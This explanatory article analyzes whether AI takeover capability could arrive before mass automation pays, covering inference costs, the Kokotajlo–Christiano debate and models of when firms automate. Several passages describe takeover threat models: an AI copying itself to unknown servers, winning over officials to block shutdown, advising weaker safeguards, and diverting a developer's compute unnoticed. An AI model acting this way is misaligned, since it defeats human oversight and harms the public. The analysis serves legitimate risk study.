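# Does AI have to be cheaper than people before it can take over? Running costs, labor displacement and takeover capability

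## Background: the price of running AI, replacing workers, and seizing control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot win it back. Mass automation of work is a separate possibility, in which employers hand so many jobs to AI that the economy needs far fewer workers. Both would require very capable systems, but price complicates treating the spread of AI through the workforce as an early warning of takeover. An employer has little reason to replace a clerk with software that costs more than the clerk, while someone trying to take over a country may accept the higher cost as long as the software works and they can afford to keep running it.

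### Training, running and copying a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and other data. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips use those numbers to compute an answer to a request. "Inference cost" is the cost of inference for a given piece of work, excluding training.

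*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a model's usual life as a development stage that needs a great deal of computing power ("compute"), followed by a deployment stage in which many copies can run. The two stages compete for the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, and that about 44% of it went to inference rather than training and experiments. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up different kinds of hardware.

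A developer pays for training once, however much use the model then gets. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on when organizations swap people for AI, writes the cost of each use as

T/n + M

where T is the cost of training, n is the number of uses and M is the cost of running the model once. Suppose training costs $1 billion. Spread over ten billion tasks, that adds ten cents to each. Spread over a hundred tasks, it adds $10 million to each. So a model built for wide commercial use carries a small training charge per task, while a model built for one purpose carries all of it. Whoever already holds a trained model faces only M. That would include a misaligned AI system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) that turned to its own ends after a company had paid to train it for ordinary business.

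An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own tasks. Going from one instance to a million takes no new training, but it does take a lot of hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists memory, energy, communication and maintenance as requirements. The same paper warns against inferring capability from the number of copies, because copies of one model may share the same weaknesses, produce outputs that aren't independent, and coordinate badly. If the model is mediocre at strategy, running more copies can produce more plans quickly without making the plans better.

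Instances also run at different speeds, so a raw count is hard to compare with a workforce. Analysts therefore use the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI running time needed to do as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference hardware could run about 7 million worker-equivalents of GPT-5, the company's main model of 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 could do. The model could not do most jobs from end to end, so this capacity was not equivalent to 7 million additional employees.

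### Tokens and what they cost

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short runs of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Developers that sell access to their models usually price it per million tokens.

The price of a token depends on its type. Input tokens are what the user supplies. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they typically cost several times as much. Cached input is input that the system processed in an earlier request and can reuse, and is steeply discounted. Reasoning tokens are those the model generates to work through a problem before its visible answer, and OpenAI bills them as output.

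In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and 40 cents per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 and $40 as Astra for the company's top public model, and double those prices for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster.

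OpenAI calculates the charge for a request by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. Suppose a user sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 7,500-word document, about 10,000 tokens, and asks for a 750-word summary, about 1,000 tokens. The input costs 8 cents and the summary 4 cents. If the model first generates 20,000 reasoning tokens, which the user never reads, they add 80 cents and make up most of the bill.

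### Why one model can cost cents or thousands of dollars

Test-time compute is the computation used while a model works on a task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more copies. Customers can often set the length of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for an earlier 2026 model, lists five effort settings at a single token price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's average cost on a broad set of test tasks ranged from $0.82 at the lowest setting to $3.26 at the highest. Token use can vary more than cost did here. Claude Fable 5.1 generated eleven times as much output at its highest setting as at its lowest, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this raised its score from 58 to 66.

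Bigger jobs cost more because the AI has more to read and write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists costs per task of $17.79 for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5 on a test built from multi-week office projects with thousands of source files.

Repeated attempts can take the figure much higher. A note on capability metrics from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $20 and works one time in a hundred, a success costs $2,000 on average. The note also cites an older result for DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, which solved close to none of its test problems on a first try, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. Paying for more attempts works only if there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones and a failure has no consequences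 beyond the fee. Computer code often meets both conditions, while a plot against a government would probably meet neither.

Copies can also work at the same time. In its own tests, Anthropic had one instance of Claude Fable 5.2 direct hundreds of others, and in some cases more than a thousand. If each instance uses $5 of tokens, a thousand instances cost $5,000 for one project.

More spending does not always reflect more useful reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. With ARC Prize's standard software around the model, a run through the whole set cost $38,166 at low effort and scored 17.5%. At maximum effort it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, probably because a model that plans badly takes more steps, and each step adds to the cost. When the testers switched to software that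 preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, the best run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The model and its token prices were the same throughout, so any estimate of what a capability costs assumes a particular setup, and a better one may exist.

### Token price, task cost and total bill

People who discuss whether AI is getting cheaper often mean different things. The price per token is the listed rate for using a model. The cost per finished task is that rate times the number of tokens the task uses, plus the cost of anything else the task needs. A company's total AI bill is the cost per task times the number of tasks, plus the cost of training if the company is a developer.

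Token prices and the cost per task can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it kept the input and output prices and cut the price of cached input by 75%. Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task still rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model produced about 1.7 times as much output. Task costs can also differ between models with the same token prices. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. They earned the same score, but Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

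The two figures for Fable 5.1's cost per task, $3.76 and $7.63, were published eight days apart. They differ because Artificial Analysis revised its tests in between, not because Anthropic raised its prices. The model's score also fell, from 66 to 53. Comparing costs per task across different sets of tasks can mislead badly.

An organization's total AI bill can rise even as the cost per task falls. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A firm that switched from Astra to Sol and then ran ten times as many tasks would pay about 50% more in total. OpenAI's own spending on compute grew from $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by Epoch AI's figures, but that growth doesn't show that any particular task became more expensive. Cost per task is the relevant figure for comparing AI with a human worker,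 while the total bill is better evidence of how much money and hardware an organization can put behind AI if it wants to.

### Parity, displacement and takeover

Cost parity is the point at which a finished piece of work costs the same from AI as from a human worker of adequate skill. If a translator charges $200 to translate a contract, AI reaches parity when its translation also costs $200, including the cost of having a person check it. The cost ratio is the AI cost divided by the human cost for the same completed task, so a ratio below 1 means the AI is cheaper. METR uses the inverse, dividing the human cost by the AI cost.

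Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging a program, while GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10 of output tokens. The cost ratio is therefore between 0.01 and 0.2, counting only the tokens. In its note, METR recommends including every cost, such as the experiments an agent runs, and an employer would also count the time of whoever reviews the fix.

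The ratio exists only for work that the AI can complete. METR represents each model as a curve of performance against spending, and some levels of performance are out of reach at any budget. A common measure of what a model can do is its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. The time horizon does not measure price. The lag to parity is the time between when AI first has a capability at any price and when that price falls to human cost. If AI first became able to draft a sound merger agreement in 2026, for $5,000, and the cost fell to a lawyer's $1,000 in 2028, the lag would be two years.

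Labor displacement happens when employers use AI in place of people so widely that total demand for human work falls. A bank that replaces its call center with AI has automated some jobs, but there is no displacement if the staff find similar work elsewhere and employers overall want as much labor as before. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, simulates the two extremes. In one, workers move smoothly into tasks that AI has not yet automated, and in the other they leave the labor force permanently.

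A takeover attempt is an effort by a misaligned AI system to gain control that people cannot reverse. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developer does not know about, win over the officials it advises, and use them to block any move to shut it down. Cheating on a test or leaking a file is misbehavior, but not a takeover attempt.

Takeover-relevant capability is the level of skill at which an AI system's attempt to seize control would have a real chance of success, regardless of what the system costs to run. A model that would need a warehouse full of chips to succeed still has this capability, and a model doesn't gain it just by being cheap enough to run in every office in the world. The definition doesn't include motive, since a system might have the skill and never try.

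### The question

An employer compares the cost of AI with a wage, but an AI system seeking control, or a group of people using one to seek it, compares the cost with the value of control, discounted by the chance of failure. An office worker's wage is a few hundred dollars a day, whereas the value of controlling a state or the world economy has no obvious upper limit. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* illustrates this contrast with a scenario, one of several, in which a single very smart AI costs a million dollars a day to run. An actor seeking control is limited in practice by how much money and how many chips it can obtain. Could takeover-relevant capability therefore exist well before mass automation is profitable, and if so, for how long?

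An answer has to give an order of events and a length of time. Call K the date at which takeover-relevant capability first exists at any price. Call J the date at which AI can first do most paid work at any price, and L the lag to parity for that work. Mass automation begins to pay at J + L, so the gap is

J + L − K

and a negative result means that automation pays first. If AI could do most jobs and could also take over from the same year, and the lag were two years, takeover would be possible for two years before mass automation made business sense. If the job skills arrived three years ahead of the takeover skills, the same lag would put profitable automation a year ahead. Actual displacement would come later than J + L in either case, because firms take time to reorganize. High running costs make L longer. They do not settle whether J or K comes first, and two people who agree completely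 about prices can still disagree about that.

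## The argument that a takeover could run on a few expensive systems

In 2020, people forecasting AI often measured its impact by economic growth. One popular definition of transformative AI was software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Kokotajlo's essay argued against this. He cared more about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argued that it could come years before world GDP started growing unusually fast.

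Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but each would depend on its own set of capabilities and follow them after some delay. Anyone who expects the two at about the same time has to argue that both sets of capabilities will arrive together and that the delays will match. Kokotajlo thought the burden of proof was on the people who expect this.

### One system at a million dollars a day

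Price is one of several reasons he gave for thinking a takeover could come first. New capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems, and the price falls later as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Speeding up the whole economy may require automating many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than people, but a single very smart system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction.

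Kokotajlo also described a scenario in which a government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centers and scales up existing designs. This produces an AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across many fields) that costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought. It is worse than people at recognizing and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behavior. It is clever enough to neutralize its opposition, perhaps by convincing the government that a few safeguards will keep it safe. The point of no return passes soon afterward, but the economy changes little until the system gets much cheaper or much more capable.

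Neutralizing the opposition is an easy standard to meet. In 2020 Kokotajlo saw the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers, whom officials could easily go on ignoring. But winning an argument about safeguards is only a first step toward irreversible control, and the later steps might require many more copies of the AI or much more time.

A takeover could also come before rapid economic growth for reasons unrelated to running costs. Growth might be delayed because new products need factories, established firms defend their markets, or rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market. In an addition to the LessWrong version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo credits the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with another possibility, that regulation keeps AI from transforming the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around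 the rules. In a second scenario of Kokotajlo's, the technology for rapid growth exists several years before any AI that could take over, but it spreads so slowly that the takeover still comes before the growth. If that technology were already cheap, mass automation would become profitable before a takeover became possible, so J + L − K would be negative, but employers would not yet have automated.

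### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. By the estimates he uses, world output was then still close to its trend since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

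Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population was growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while rough estimates put the actual worldwide increase closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that the point of no return had already passed by 1700, but he conceded that the case supported his argument less than he had thought.

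The precedent is also weak evidence about price. European merchants were already using ocean-going ships for trade, so the ships' cost is not an obvious reason why growth came later. The history does support the more general claim that control can change hands before an economy is transformed, but Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the precedent.

### Five premises

The price argument can be rebuilt from five premises.

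1. A new capability is expensive to run when it first appears. This is an empirical claim, and price records can test it. It would be false if new capabilities usually cost less than human labor from the day they appeared.
2. Labor displacement requires cost parity. This is partly economic theory, since a firm that pays more for the same work loses money. A few firms might still pay extra for speed or for work they can't hire anyone to do. Widespread replacement of workers by AI that costs more than they do would refute the premise.
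3. A takeover attempt needs few copies. This is empirical too, but nobody can safely run the experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect. A convincing case that every workable plan needs hundreds of thousands of copies would refute it for any budget a company is likely to have.
4. Takeover-relevant capability arrives no later than cheap general labor. In the notation used earlier, K ≤ J + L. If AI did most paid work for less than people earn and still could not outmaneuver a government, this would be false.
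5. The interval is long enough to matter. Its length is empirical, and how long is long enough depends on the purpose. An attempt might need three months, while a government that was counting on job losses as a warning might need years to prepare without them. Going from $10,000 an hour to $50 is a 200-fold drop, which takes about 2.3 years if prices fall tenfold a year. A drop that took only a few weeks would refute the premise.

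The fourth premise nearly assumes the conclusion, because high prices and the need for parity imply only that L is positive and leave open which kind of skill AI develops first.

Kokotajlo makes what he calls a fork argument about when AI gains the strategically relevant skills. If the skills arrive together, AI goes from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply, and he expects growth to accelerate shortly after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that cause a point of no return. GDP is a poor guide in both cases, which is what he set out to show. But only the case where the skills arrive together favors an early takeover, and the gap between the point of no return and faster growth may be short there.

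He also answers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over, so economic growth should speed up somewhat first. He thinks that if noticeably faster growth requires automating, say, 30% of human tasks, AI may well have automated enough tasks by then for at least one kind of takeover. That depends on which tasks make up the 30%. Bookkeeping, translation, customer service and driving employ a great many people, and an AI that did all of them might still be very bad at planning a coup.

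Kokotajlo did not present this as proof, and wrote that the point of no return could also arrive just as growth picks up, or years later. In a later review of the essay, he wrote more definitely that it would probably come before growth picks up.

### Two inequalities

The difference between an employer's problem and a would-be ruler's can be written down. Let c be the cost of running AI for as much work as a person does in an hour, and w the hourly cost of employing that person. Displacement needs

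c < w

Now let N be the number of copies that a takeover needs, T the number of hours each must run, and B the available budget. Takeover needs

N × T × c ≤ B

The wage appears only in the first inequality. An attempt is therefore affordable at a time when replacing workers does not pay if

w ≤ c ≤ B / (N × T)

Take ten copies of Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour system and run them around the clock for 90 days. Each copy runs for 2,160 hours, so the bill is

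10 × 2,160 × $10,000 = $216 million

People paid $50 an hour would work the same number of hours for about $1.1 million. The AI system costs 200 times as much, so no employer would use it for ordinary office work. But a leading AI company could easily afford the $216 million attempt. That is about 2% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so the attempt would cost a little under 2% of its average quarterly compute spending.

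The result is very sensitive to N. The table gives the highest hourly cost per copy at which a 90-day attempt fits the budget.

| Copies needed | With $216 million | With $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | about $463,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | about $4,630 |
| 2,000 | $50 | about $2,310 |
| 100,000 | $1 | about $46 |

At a $50 wage, the smaller budget covers up to 2,000 copies that each cost as much as a person, and the larger one covers about 93,000. A takeover that needs more copies than that is affordable only if AI is cheaper than people. The argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how many copies a takeover would need.

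Kokotajlo had in mind a single enormous model, but a capability can also be expensive because it takes hundreds of cheaper instances working together. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price is $40 per million output tokens. An instance generating 100 tokens a second would produce 360,000 tokens in an hour, at a cost of $14.40, ignoring input. Spending $10,000 an hour would therefore run about 700 instances at once, and each of the ten "copies" in the example would be a team of 700.

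The cost of a 90-day run also depends on how fast the system thinks. Kokotajlo's price is per hour of subjective thought, and the $216 million assumes about human speed. At the same price per subjective hour, a system that thought ten times faster could do the same thinking in nine days for the same money, or ten times as much in 90 days for $2.16 billion. A very large model might be slower than people. At a fifth of human speed, it would take 450 days to do 90 days of thinking, which would give people more time to notice.

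### Who pays for an expensive system

This shows that an early takeover attempt could be affordable, not that one is likely. The system would also need the skill to succeed, a reason to try, and access to the budget B, which would belong to someone else.

About 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that their owners could declare to inspectors, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 summary of a proposal from Kokotajlo's team. A misaligned system that needed a lot of hardware would have trouble finding it elsewhere. It could use its developer's chips, find backers who wanted its help, or try to get its own money to rent computing power.

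It would be hard for an expensive AI to earn its running costs honestly, because its work is worth less than it costs to run, which is also why employers aren't buying it. An AI that costs $10,000 an hour and does work that clients value at $50 an hour loses $9,950 every hour. To support itself, it would have to steal or do something people can't do at a comparable price. A cheap AI could pay for more copies of itself by doing ordinary jobs.

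Secretly using the developer's chips would also be difficult. At $10,000 an hour each, ten copies would use $2.4 million of computing a day, and somebody may ask what it is for. Anthropic's entire quarterly spending would pay for only about 460 copies. A company with so few copies would probably ration them and track what each was doing, and it could afford to watch them closely. A human monitor at $100 an hour adds 1% to the cost of a $10,000-an-hour system but would make a $1-an-hour system about a hundred times more expensive. Even close monitoring could fail, because the monitor might not understand what the system was doing.

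These difficulties mostly disappear if the AI never has to divert resources. In the $10,000-an-hour scenario, a government is already paying for the system and listening to its advice, and the system achieves its aims by giving bad advice about safeguards. The accounts would show no unexplained spending. A head of state who wanted AI's help to stay in power could also pay openly, out of a security budget. An expensive takeover is therefore more plausible when the people paying for the system trust it or share its aims than when a rogue copy has to fund itself.

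### Hardware limits and software limits

The question of whether the first human-level AI would be scarce or plentiful predates Kokotajlo's essay. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument that cheap, brain-scale computing power would bring human-level AI within a couple of decades. Sandberg summarized their talk the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) and distinguished two cases.

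If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. It needs something like the largest computer of its day, which leaves little computing power for more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as people add hardware. If software is the limit, computers keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. When researchers find those ideas, there is already a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. Salamon (2011) likewise argued that a software-limited AI might run far faster than a human from the start.

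Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early arrival of human-level AI would probably be gradual and a late one abrupt. In the hardware-limited case, the first systems would be expensive, but they would also be scarce, so a takeover would have to work with very few copies. In the software-limited case, running costs may be below wages from the beginning, which would put L close to zero. A takeover could still come before displacement, since a project can start using its copies in a day and firms take years to reorganize, but high running costs would not be the reason.

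The hardware needed to train a leading AI model can then run a great many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that shortly after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This counts against the premise that new capabilities start out expensive to run, at least for abilities that a model gains in training. The premise fits abilities that depend on heavy test-time compute much better, because the user pays for that compute again on every task.

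### Christiano's expectation that the economy changes first

Christiano thinks AI systems will transform the world before any are strong enough to take it over. His 2018 test for this kind of "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Despite the name, a doubling in four years would be far faster than any growth in modern history.

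Kokotajlo and Christiano discussed *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and Kokotajlo described the conversation in his review beneath the essay. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies will have time to deploy each system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but still believed that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before that acceleration.

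Christiano later became less sure of his own test. Commenting on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an essay arguing that AI might barely affect GDP until it is close to transformative, he gave a simple model in which AI can do anything people do and total output is the sum of human and AI output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, which took the total from about 101 to 200. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a four-year doubling, so the scenario just passes his test for slow takeoff.

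Faster AI growth reverses the result. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the total economy first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. The previous four years added only about an eighth to the economy. Christiano thought several things would make takeoff slower than in this model, including the time needed to build computers and the extra value of people and AI working together. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on takeoffs close to the boundary between fast and slow.

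He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the matter open. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion in annualized revenue by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). At that pace, revenue would grow 7.5 times in a year, well above the tripling at which Christiano's model switches from slow to fast. The pace may not last, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter but was growing more slowly. The $105 billion is also only about a thousandth of world output, so revenue would have to grow much more before the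 model's prediction could come true.

Some economists expect growth to trail AI's abilities by much longer than Christiano does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, Kokotajlo's position on GDP is stronger than Christiano's, because a very capable AI could act for many years before growth took off. Their forecast gives little support to the premise about running costs, however, since they expect long lags even as AI improves rapidly. Many people could also lose their jobs while the economy grew at 4% or 5%, so a late acceleration in GDP would not mean that displacement came late.

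## Economic models of when firms replace workers with AI

The inequality c < w compares two hourly prices, but an employer deciding whether to automate a task also has to count the costs of adapting the AI to the firm's work, of checking its output, and of mistakes that get through. These costs can make AI more expensive than a worker even when inference is almost free.

### The replacement condition

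Suppose a firm expects to do a task V times before its AI system needs replacing. Setting the system up costs S. Each use then costs M for inference, C for checking and E for errors, where E is the expected cost of mistakes beyond those a person would make. The total is S + V × (M + C + E). Paying people instead costs V × H, where H is the human cost of doing the task once. Dividing both totals by V gives the condition for replacing the worker:

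S/V + M + C + E < H

For example, suppose a wholesaler enters 20,000 supplier invoices a year. A clerk on $30 an hour spends six minutes on each, so H is $3. Connecting an AI model to the accounting system and testing it costs $150,000, and the setup lasts three years, or 60,000 invoices. Each invoice uses about 10,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, which cost 5 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. The clerk spends a minute checking each entry. One entry in a hundred still has an error that the clerk would not have made, and each of these errors costs $40. The table compares this firm with one that has ten times as many invoices.

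| Cost per invoice | 20,000 a year | 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Inference | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Checking | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Extra errors | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| AI total | $3.45 | $1.20 |
| Clerk | $3.00 | $3.00 |

The smaller firm should keep its clerk, and even free inference would only lower the AI's cost to $3.40. Excluding setup costs, the AI saves $2.05 per invoice, so the firm would need to process about 73,000 invoices over three years to recover the $150,000 it spends on setup.

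Checking time can matter more than setup costs. If the clerk needs five minutes to check an entry, the saving per invoice before setup costs drops to 5 cents, and the firm needs three million invoices to break even. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the firm can't break even at any volume.

The lag to parity therefore depends on more than the price of inference. Cheaper chips reduce M but not the time a clerk spends reading the AI's work. A more reliable model would reduce C and E, but the firm may have to wait for that gain in capability no matter how much it is willing to pay.

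### Minimum viable scale

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out a version of this condition for the US economy, limited to computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Earlier studies had counted the tasks that AI might be able to do, and Svanberg and colleagues asked which of those tasks a firm would save money by automating. Their "minimum viable scale" is the volume at which the average cost of using the system equals the cost of equally capable human labor.

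They went through a US government database of occupations and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that computer vision could do, such as inspecting products for damage. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate the work has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate using scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and computing used to train it. For firms of different sizes, they compared five years of the system's costs with five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task.

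The study uses the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The study assumes engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or almost $3 million over five years. By the study's formula, inference for the bakery would cost at most $240 a year. A firm would need roughly 200 bakers to break even on the engineering costs alone.

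Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of US non-farm pay, and Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate tasks making up 23% of that. If the AI's work were worth twice as much as the worker's, the share rose only to 30%. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, it rose to 49%. Large cost reductions had such modest effects because tasks differ so much in how much labor they use that some would justify a $100 million system and others would not justify a $1,000 one.

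Sharing systems between firms made a much bigger difference. If one system could do a given task for every firm in the country, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88% of vision-task wages. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such sharing would happen quickly, because firms guard their data and it is hard to get many of them onto one platform.

These estimates are out of date because they use 2023 prices and a model with 144 million parameters, which engineers had to retrain for each task. Many firms can now rent a general-purpose model that accepts images, and its developer has already spread the cost of training it over millions of customers. Firms still face the cost of customizing the model, which some of the same researchers describe in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. A parts manufacturer's own catalog, for example, is unlikely to be in any public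 model's training data.

*Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) had already used a fixed cost for each automated task to explain why workers' share of income fell in US manufacturing and retail even though it rose at the typical firm. Large firms automated because they could spread the cost over more output, while most others did not.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such costs into a model of the whole economy, fitted to US firms' use of computer vision in 2023. It projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. Scale explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people, or roughly three-quarters according to a summary of the paper's March 2026 draft. Real wages rise throughout the projection, so firms that employ most workers could adopt a kind of AI without labor displacement. But the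 projection covers one narrow technology, so it is weak evidence about AI that could do most jobs.

### The rising cost of accuracy

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either replaces its workers on a task or leaves them in place. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate a system to buy, with people finishing whatever the AI cannot. In simplified form, the firm minimizes

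(1 − r) × W + A

where W is what it now pays people for the part of the task that AI could do, r is the share of that labor the AI saves, and A is the cost of the AI. A more accurate system raises both r and A. Each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing than the one before, so A climbs ever more steeply. The firm should stop when another dollar spent on accuracy saves only a dollar of labor, which often happens before r reaches 1.

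In the model, r depends on how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal that is equally likely to belong to any of 500 species. The uncertainty is ln 500, or about 6.2. If the AI narrows the list to five, ln 5 remains, or about 1.6. The AI has removed 74% of the uncertainty, and if the job requires near certainty, the model counts 74% of the biologist's time as saved. This assumed link between uncertainty and time draws on psychology experiments in which people take longer to react when they have more uncertainty to resolve. It may not hold for skilled work, since choosing among five similar species could take as long as starting from scratch.

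Harder tasks need much more investment. Li and colleagues estimate that a small training run saves 80% of the labor when the task is to choose between two options, but only 35% when there are 500. With four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times larger, the savings rise to 91% and 75%.

When every firm has to develop its own system, automation is cost-effective for tasks that make up 10.8% of vision-task wages, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. When the whole economy shares systems, the share rises to 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation. Li and colleagues say partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their figures support this mainly for firms that develop AI alone. A model sold by the token is closer to the shared case, although each buyer still has to adapt it.

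More broadly, the Brookings article argues that if scaling laws hold, almost any level of performance is achievable at some price, and nearly all progress in AI amounts to making performance cheaper. If that were true of strategy and deception, takeover-relevant capability might be available at an enormous price long before AI did most jobs cheaply. However, researchers measure scaling laws on tasks with right answers, such as classifying images, and have no comparable curve for outmaneuvering a government.

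### Why the wage is not a fixed bar

So far H has been a fixed number. In an economy with a lot of AI, wages and the price of computing would both change.

Comparative advantage can keep people employed even when AI is better at their jobs and costs less to run. Suppose the chips needed for an hour of bookkeeping cost $1 to run, and a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. Suppose also that the same chips could do an hour of drug design worth $200, and that there are too few chips for all the drug design companies want. Those companies will bid the rent up to about $200 an hour. Anyone who wants AI bookkeeping will have to pay that rent too, so hiring the bookkeeper is cheaper.

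*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing. (Restrepo discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Either computing or algorithms can limit the transition to that economy. If computing is the limit, AI becomes able to do a task some time before there is enough computing to make automating it worthwhile. If algorithms are the limit, computing is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as the software can do it. The lag L is positive in the first case and close to zero in the second, much as in Shulman and Sandberg's contrast between hardware and software limits.

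When computing power is the limit, AI and workers can cost the same for a while. Once chip rents fall enough for AI to match the bookkeeper's $30 wage, the wage and the cost of AI fall together, and bookkeepers gradually move to other work until none are left. A cost ratio close to 1 could then mean that displacement is already under way in that occupation, so anyone waiting for the ratio to fall well below 1 would react too late.

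Restrepo also calculates how an economy should divide scarce computing between research and production, and concludes that research should usually get priority early on. This describes the best use of computing and does not forecast what companies will do. If companies did follow it, they would use the most capable AI in laboratories well before they used it in offices. Even AI that cost almost nothing to power could then stay out of ordinary jobs for years, because the computing it runs on would be more valuable in research.

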